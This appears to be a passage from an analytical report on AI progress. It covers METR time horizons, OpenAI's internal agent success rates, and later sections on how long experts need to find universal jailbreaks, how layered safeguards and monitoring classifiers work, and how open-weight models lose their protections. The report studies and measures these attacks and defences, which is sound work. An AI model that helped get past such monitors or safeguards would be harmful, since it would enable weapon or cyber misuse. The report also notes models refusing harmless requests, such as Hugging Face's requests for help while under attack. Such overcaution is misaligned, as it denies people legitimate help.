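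The philosopher Toby Ord objects instead that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, he argues, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. That is just below the interval for the AECI but inside METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez considers this a fair point about the scores, but she cites a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. It also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a ratio of around two.

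Anthropic has also been spending more. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't show how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training compute grew, but steady growth would already have contributed to the earlier trend. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

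These positions conflict less than they seem to. Imas and Garicano consider spending in general, while METR's firmest claim is only about training compute. Anthropic's spending on running Claude as a research assistant could count as an input in one analysis and as AI's contribution in the other.

The ratio of Anthropic's recent pace to its earlier pace depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. METR says one possible reason for an overestimate is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was a fifth higher than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. On Epoch's scale, Anthropic's later pace is 1.7 times its own earlier pace but 1.5 times the frontier's earlier pace. METR's summary does not correct for this. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani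 quote METR's statement that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That claim depends directly on how typical those two years were.

Finally, the AECI consists largely of tasks that a program or another model can grade. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so scores on them may rise faster than ability at work that is harder to grade. Epoch raised the same concern about the 2024 acceleration because the three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR accepts the limitation and restricts its estimate to well-specified tasks.

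But it adds that the index has sometimes understated real progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index can miss gains like these when its tests include no problems as hard as the ones models have just learned to solve.

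## Success rates on real work

People write benchmark tasks so that a program or another model can grade them. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own researchers give them in their ordinary work. Agents succeed at these tasks less often than METR's time horizons would suggest. How fast they are improving depends heavily on the success rate required. OpenAI's figures imply that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every five months at a 50% success rate and about every 19 months at 80%.

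### OpenAI's internal record

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%. An agent succeeds only if it finishes the task without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

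Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. OpenAI said in September that, for an earlier version of the figures, it had an AI agent classify the outcomes of researchers' tasks, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving tasks out can change the success rate a lot. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 41 clearly failed and 24 were unclear, the success rate would be 46% without the unclear tasks, 35% if they had all failed, and 59% if they had all succeeded.

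OpenAI changed its method between the two posts, so the September and November figures don't form a single series. In the September post, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Going by the November figures, such an intern would fail at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks if left alone.

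Success varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines the rates in OpenAI's post with two more from iXBT.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

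These differences affect the trend because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were code for serving models, the rates above would give an average of 36%. If two fifths were monitoring, the average would be 47%, even if no agent had improved. Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, both of which agents now do well. Some of the rise in success since March may therefore come from a shift toward such tasks.

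Higher spending may also have contributed. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. According to EconoTimes, possible reasons for the increase include more activity, a switch to more expensive models and changes to the scaffold. Larger token budgets let models solve more tasks, so the record reflects the combined effect of each month's models, scaffolds and budgets.

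### One record, two doubling times

OpenAI's four percentages are just enough to draw METR's logistic curve for each month. The horizons below were calculated from those percentages and are not OpenAI's own results. The calculation assigns each group of tasks the geometric mean of its shortest and longest times, which is 170 minutes for the two-to-four-hour group and 339 minutes for the four-to-eight-hour group.

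Halving the length of a task doubled the odds of success in March, from 0.15 on the longer tasks to 0.30 on the shorter ones. In October, it multiplied the odds by only 1.6, from 0.54 to 0.85.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

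Over the seven months from March to October, the 50% horizon became 2.6 times as long, but the 80% horizon became only 1.3 times as long because the curve flattened. The 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon in March and an eighth in October.

The 80% horizons are much less certain than the 50% horizons. Both 80% horizons are less than an eighth of the middle length of the shorter group, far from any data used in the calculation. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, with a doubling time of about six months. At 38%, it would be less than seven minutes, shorter than in March. The 50% horizon would stay between 121 and 141 minutes. Errors of three percentage points are quite possible. OpenAI's September chart allowed data points based on as few as 50 sessions, and at that sample size, the standard error of a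 35% success rate is nearly seven percentage points.

Success rates on shorter tasks are the best check. The two curves imply that agents barely improved on 15-minute tasks, from 77% to 81%, while their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled. Naam also estimates the latest 80% horizon at 16 minutes, using OpenAI's monthly results for tasks of different lengths. But he first raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faults in the agents' tools, so the horizon based on OpenAI's unadjusted results is shorter. He also found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. His analysis supports a short 80% horizon and slow growth, but not a doubling time of exactly 19 months.

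An adjustment like Naam's can have a large effect. If one request in ten was impossible for anyone, excluding those requests raises the 80% horizon for October, calculated from two points, from 16 minutes to 26.

Such requests may also help explain why the curve flattened. A vague instruction or a broken tool can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a five-hour one. As agents get better at long tasks, these problems cause a larger share of the remaining failures, so success depends less on task length. Errors in the estimated lengths would also flatten the curve, as METR found with its own tasks, but they would explain the change since March only if they had grown.

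An average success rate also doesn't show whether agents succeed consistently on the same job. The 79% for monitoring training runs could mean that agents always succeed on about four fifths of the runs and never on the rest, or that they succeed about four times in five on each run. The difference matters to someone who wants to hand over a routine job permanently, because they need an agent that gets it right every time.

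### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He predicts 80% horizons from capability index scores, assuming the horizon doubles with every five points, and compares them with the horizons he finds in practice inside the companies. For OpenAI, he predicts nearly nine hours and finds 16 minutes, a 33-fold difference. For Google, he predicts about six hours and finds nine minutes, a 41-fold difference. By the same comparison, the horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very fast progress, are more than 100 times too long. Google published its success rates for only one period, with the release of its Gemini Argon model, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

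OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are based on predicted horizons. METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview give smaller ratios. Its 80% horizon of four hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and its 50% horizon of about 16 hours is seven times the 133 minutes calculated above. The ratios are probably higher for the newer models that OpenAI's researchers were using by October. But the gap seems much wider at 80% than at 50%, because success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer in OpenAI's record than on METR's tasks.

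Part of the gap may arise because the length of a task depends on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a few software fixes. If OpenAI's task lengths refer to its own researchers, who know their code, this difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's baseline workers, but points out that his gaps are several times larger than that.

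How much of the gap this reply explains depends on how OpenAI estimated the time tasks take people. Its September post refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the estimates assume a capable engineer who is new to the code, they are already comparable to METR's, and this reply explains none of the gap.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. Researchers may be handing over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours had increased nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

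This is good evidence that people delegate longer tasks, but OpenAI reports success separately for each range of lengths, so a ten-hour task does not lower the success rate for tasks of two to four hours. The answer to Naam works only if tasks of the same length have also become harder, for instance because researchers now give vaguer instructions. That is plausible, but the growth in monitoring and technical help suggests that they have become easier. Researchers presumably also don't delegate many of the tasks they expect an agent to fail. If so, agents would do worse on research work as a whole than on the recorded tasks.

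Forecasts depend more on how fast the gap grows than on its current size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-work horizons doubled every 4.2 months, as METR's 80% horizons have since late 2024, they would reach Naam's predicted level after 21 months. If they doubled every 19 months, they would take eight years.

The gap has grown much less at the 50% threshold than at 80%. The 50% horizon in OpenAI's record grew 2.6-fold in seven months. At the recent rate on METR's longer tasks, tenfold a year, it would have grown 3.8-fold, so the gap would have widened by a little under half. OpenAI's record is therefore strong evidence that benchmark horizons don't measure how long a real task an agent can do reliably. It is weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because that conclusion depends on the 80% threshold and on only a few months of data.

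### Work that needs judgment

OpenAI's record leaves out work whose outcome is unclear, which includes much office work. Lee notes that it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Developers also find it harder to train models for such work by rewarding success. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

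The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Both findings can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

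The change in ratings suggests that models are getting better at designing evaluations, but it doesn't give a doubling time because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

Researchers at OpenAI also see judgment as the area where they are still ahead of the models. According to iXBT, post-training and safety staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Pre-training staff said they had developed some solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another was confident that they were better than the models at picking ideas worth pursuing, but not that this would last long. These answers are weak evidence, because people may overrate their own part in a success. They are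 consistent with OpenAI's usage data, in which high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced up to August. But that could also mean that researchers seldom ask for help with planning.

### Trials of developer productivity

Even a successful agent may not save time, because someone has to write the request, check the result and fix any mistakes. TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct.

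In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure the net effect of AI tools on how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks. The tools slowed them down, by 19% according to the web summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. That result is now of historical interest because the models are several generations old. The developers were also working on code they knew well, where an agent that is new to the code has the least to offer.

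METR's follow-up study suggests that more recent models speed developers up considerably. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the data show. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the others, AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps three of the five faster tasks out of the study, the measured saving falls to 14%.

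Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task misleading. If three tasks that would each take an hour run side by side and each takes 90 minutes, every task looks 50% slower, but the developer finishes all three in half the usual time. METR is exploring other methods, such as automatically analyzing transcripts of agents' work.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and while the answers show that researchers value the agents highly, they do not measure how much time the agents save. OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown considerably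 since 2025, so the count does not isolate the effect of the agents.

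## How long experts need to defeat safeguards

As agents become able to do more real work, they could also give more help to someone who wants to build a weapon or attack a network, so safeguards matter more. AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, that time rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is good evidence that companies can make a model much harder to misuse, but one comparison doesn't establish a trend. In mid-2026, AISI was still breaking a leading model's safeguards within hours.

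### Layers of protection

Companies protect their models in layers, so an attack has to get past all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a typical set of layers. The models are trained to refuse some requests, and OpenAI also monitors conversations live. A fast classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) checks whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or cyber risks. If it does, a slower model compares the conversation with OpenAI's rules and blocks high-risk answers. For Sol and Terra, the two most capable models in the family, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through.

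Other measures work more slowly. OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and may restrict or ban the account. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, fix the weakness and test again. Vetted researchers can apply for less restricted versions, so the company can be stricter with everyone else.

On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each harmful exchange independently had a 19.4% chance of getting through, ten in a row would get through about once in 13 million tries. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the misses are no longer independent when the same attack works every time. That is why AISI and the companies worry more about universal jailbreaks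 than about single bad answers.

Stricter protection also blocks more legitimate work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some cyber requests that are probably harmless, and it widened this safety margin for Claude Fable 5. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. A long time to jailbreak is therefore more impressive if the model also rarely blocks harmless requests, but AISI's measure doesn't account for how often that happens.

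A company can also loosen one layer while it tightens another. With trained refusals as the only safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.3% of severe biology requests safely, down slightly from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. In return, it answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7%. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards as a whole block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

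### What expert time measures

AISI counts a universal jailbreak only if the prohibited information it extracts is almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. Accuracy matters because an attack that makes a model comply but ruins its answers is of little use to an attacker.

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the staff who play the attackers), called expert time a "pretty rough" metric in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) and said they were working on better measures.

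The time needed depends on who is attacking and what they know. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The experts also gain experience with each model, so a later model may look weaker than it would have if the same team had tested it a year earlier. They often have information that real attackers lack, too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

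Expert hours measure the effort to discover a jailbreak, which can be much greater than the effort to reuse it. Until the developer fixes the weakness, others may be able to apply a published attack in minutes. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break therefore offers more protection if the developer repairs it within a day than if the repair takes a month, but AISI's measure is the same in both cases.

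Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does most of the searching, the expert's time no longer measures the full effort, and evaluators also need to report how much computing the program used.

### From 10 minutes to seven hours

AISI compared two unnamed AI systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the older system. The newer one took over seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well on requests related to biological misuse, so the newer system took about 40 times as much effort to break.

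AISI measured success in this comparison by how often the model complied. It cautions that compliance may not indicate the real risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

A fortyfold increase in six months is 5.3 doublings, or one about every five weeks. Nobody claims that safeguards are improving at that rate, and two data points can't show whether growth is exponential. AISI also does not say whether the same company made both systems, so some of the difference may reflect who made each system rather than when it was released.

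The two times also measure different kinds of work. Breaking the older system only required finding an existing attack, while breaking the newer one required inventing one. The older system would probably have taken longer to break if nobody had published an attack on it. The table shows how much the implied growth rate depends on the older system's time, assuming the newer system took exactly seven hours.

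| Time to break the older system | Increase | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (AISI's result) | 42-fold | 1.1 months |
| 1 hour (hypothetical) | 7-fold | 2.1 months |
| 2 hours (hypothetical) | 3.5-fold | 3.3 months |

The 10-minute figure is still a fair measure of how exposed the older system was, since anyone could have used the public attack, but it is a poor starting point for a growth curve.

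Luck could also have affected the result, because AISI gives only one time for each system. Under a simple model in which an expert has the same chance of finding an attack in every minute of searching, single searches of 10 minutes and seven hours would be compatible with a true difference of anywhere from 1.1-fold to about 1,600-fold (95% interval). Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because according to AISI, several companies had added new layers of protection and were finding and fixing jailbreaks faster. But the size of the improvement is much less certain than the single figure of 40 suggests.

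Later results don't fit a five-week doubling either. The newer system came out by October 2025, so at that rate, by July 2026 a leading model should have taken 1,000 hours or more to break. But at that time AISI was often finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. Those attacks concerned cyber security rather than biology, and AISI had unusually good access, so they don't show that safeguards had become weaker.

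### Differences between companies and kinds of request

Davies gave two other comparisons that put the fortyfold difference in context.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
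| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The time experts need to defeat safeguards varies almost as much between kinds of request on a single model as it does between the older and newer systems. AISI chose biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, for its main comparison. AISI found much less progress elsewhere, so the same comparison on other requests could have shown little improvement.

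Companies often build a monitoring model for one category of misuse, which leaves other requests less protected. Categories with few legitimate uses are easier to defend because strict blocking interferes less with ordinary work. Cyber misuse is harder to block because defenders and attackers both need to find weaknesses in software. AISI found uneven protection even within a single category, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

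The differences between companies reflect both how much effort each puts in and which of its products get the strongest defences. Open-weight models are a separate problem, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four models by cost instead of time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cyber security. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, either at random or with expert guidance, and tried the same attacks on every model. The announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives these results:

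| Model | Jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

This is stronger evidence of differences between companies than AISI's times, because FAR.AI names the models and tested them under identical conditions. The cost for the two strongest models is a lower bound, because the search found nothing. That bound also applies only to FAR.AI's tools and selection of attacks, some of which it deliberately held back.

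On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks became universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. An attacker with the expertise to invent new techniques and adapt them to a particular model might therefore succeed where FAR.AI's search failed. AISI, for example, did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. OpenAI worked to fix the ones that AISI reported before the launch, so both results may be correct.

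FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try another, so security depends on the least protected model they can reach. This is a good argument only if that model is capable enough for the attackers' purpose.

### Capability and robustness

One might expect smarter models to recognise malicious requests more reliably, but, as described earlier, GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attacks from a public competition. That figure, an R² of 0.097, comes from fitting a straight line that predicts each model's resistance from its GPQA score:

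R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared differences from the average)

Both quantities are sums over all the models. R² would be 1 if the line predicted every model's resistance perfectly, and 0 if it did no better than guessing the average for every model. Here R² is 0.097, which means the line's typical error is only about 5% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

The correlation coefficient, the square root of R², is about 0.31. Davies describes the relationship as slightly positive, meaning more capable models tend to be a bit more robust. The difference is small compared with the robustness companies have gained by adding safeguards.

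The R² is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. If AISI calculated the R² from those 22 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.65. The data would then be compatible with no relationship, or with one in which capability explains about 40% of the variation. The large number of attempts makes the estimate of each model's resistance more precise, but the sample for the correlation would still be 22 models.

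A low R² also doesn't prove that company effort explains the rest of the variation. GPQA covers only one kind of ability, and a straight line can miss a curved relationship. Companies with more capable models may spend more on safeguards, which would make capability look more protective than it is. AISI has better evidence for its conclusion about effort, because its staff have worked with the companies and seen particular defences make attacks harder.

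The competition data measure the average success rate of a collection of attacks, while AISI's expert times measure how long experts take to find one attack that works broadly. A model could block nearly all the attacks in a collection and still have one serious weakness, so a similar analysis of expert times might give a different result.

### New tests in 2026

AISI has published few figures since 2025 on how long experts need to defeat safeguards, and its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no second Trends Report. In May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours in AISI's 2025 result, but the type of misuse was different.

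The GPT-5.6 system card describes several rounds of testing by AISI and OpenAI, with OpenAI improving its defences after each set of reports. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, including some that let the model work on long attacks. AISI often developed these jailbreaks within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

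OpenAI's own automated search was less effective, despite using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under the best attack the search found, almost the same as without the attack. With the safeguards on, the success rate was at first 10%, then fell to zero after further repairs. The repairs stopped that attack, but AISI's results are better evidence of what a skilled attacker with inside information could still find.

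OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. OpenAI also found Astra more robust in longer interactions. These results support the claim that trained refusals have improved, but they don't show how long an expert would need to get past all the layers of safeguards together.

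Anthropic's latest published results are also encouraging but hard to compare with AISI's. On 30 June Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Bansal adds in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. Those hours are probably spread over many people with different skills and less inside information than AISI usually has, so they don't mean that Fable 5 is more than 100 times as secure as the system AISI broke in seven hours.

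Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published these tests, so outsiders cannot see what it tried or for how long.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale. Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

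### How serious is a jailbreak?

A jailbreak that is easy to find may do little harm. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

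Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but causes more false alarms in routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the attack got past a safeguard but gave users no new dangerous ability.

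The time experts need to defeat a safeguard would not distinguish this case from a much more dangerous one. Anthropic has proposed a scale that also scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on and how easily someone can turn it into a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar draft open for comment until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

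Such ratings are useful for deciding what to fix first, but they would be a poor measure of progress in safeguards, because a jailbreak's rating can fall when other tools improve, even if the safeguards haven't changed. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but today ordinary scanners can find it, so the jailbreak would add nothing.

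### Does AISI still break every system?

In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Results published since then are consistent with this. The Indian Express reported in May that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and OpenAI confirmed in July that AISI had succeeded in every round on GPT-5.6. AISI's list of posts up to late October includes no announcement of a system that withstood its attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, is not a fully independent check on AISI's work, because AISI provided part of its secretariat.

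Fable 5 is the most plausible exception. Neither FAR.AI nor the bug bounty produced a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic knew of none at the end of June. But Anthropic's June post mentions safeguard tests by CAISI, not AISI, so it doesn't show that AISI tried and failed. AISI's autumn tests of the Astra models on simulated networks don't show whether it could defeat their cyber safeguards, because it ran the tests with those safeguards off. The claim holds for the systems AISI is publicly known to have attacked up to July 2026, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to every model released since.

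A theoretical result also gives reason to expect that determined attackers will keep succeeding. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that some prompt can get past any finite set of guardrails. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt or how long the search would take. Vassilev's practical goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which takes constant testing and repair.

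On this view, how long a system withstands attack matters more than whether AISI eventually breaks it. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. Davies still expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and thinks developers are far from being able to stop dedicated attackers.

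Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that the company had put off the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). He described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That makes the decision more credible than a general statement of concern.

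The decision doesn't show that the filters on Anthropic's public models have failed or weakened. A more capable model could do more damage after a successful jailbreak, so safeguards that were adequate for Fable 5 may not be adequate for its successors, even if they take just as long to break.

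## Open-weight models and how far they trail

The safeguards on a closed model work because its developer runs the model on its own computers and decides who may use it. They no longer protect against an attacker who can download an equally capable open-weight model, so how long they remain useful depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Estimates of this lag for models released in 2026 range from about two to eight months, depending on the test and the counting rule.

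### Safeguards on public weights

A company that hosts its own model can monitor conversations, ban users, fix weaknesses and even withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Once the weights are public, users can run copies on private machines without monitoring, and the developer can't patch or recall those copies. The copies keep their trained refusals, but AISI reports that basic techniques can remove these with few resources. In its 2025 comparisons, experts got past the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on the less protected closed models.

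In July 2026, AISI tested the cyber skills of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (known outside China as Z.ai), and safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mostly ones about working out how a program functions, but staff got past the refusals by trying again. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

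Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was no better protected. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their result fits what the two government institutes found with the earlier model.

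Developers can also leave harmful material out of the training data. Removing the model's refusals then doesn't give a user an ability the model never learned, although further training might. In December 2025 AISI saw early evidence that filtering the data can prevent harmful abilities and preserve harmless ones, but it was unclear how precisely it works.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, tried the method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data and training exercises but kept general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%, so the filtering doubled the failure rate. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so in this case the method slowed the growth of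 cyber skills in open models but didn't stop it.

### The adaptation buffer

Strong safeguards on the leading models only delay misuse, because the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly. More and more developers can afford to build one, and some will not add safeguards. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about or anticipate an ability and when malicious actors can use it in practice.

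In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete exploits by itself. By Anthropic's account, the defenders' head start therefore lasted about five months. In a separate test for Epoch AI, Lee found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026). The number of vulnerabilities found probably overstates what defenders gained, because a flaw can still be exploited until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

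The buffer can be longer than the lag between models, since a public model may be hard to run. Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla published a configuration for it that uses at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. The buffer can also be shorter than the lag, because an expert may jailbreak the closed model within hours.

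Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face came under attack in 2026, closed frontier models refused its requests for help, so it used a GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news report. Open weights therefore give some help to both attackers and defenders, so a longer lag also has a downside.

### Measuring the lag

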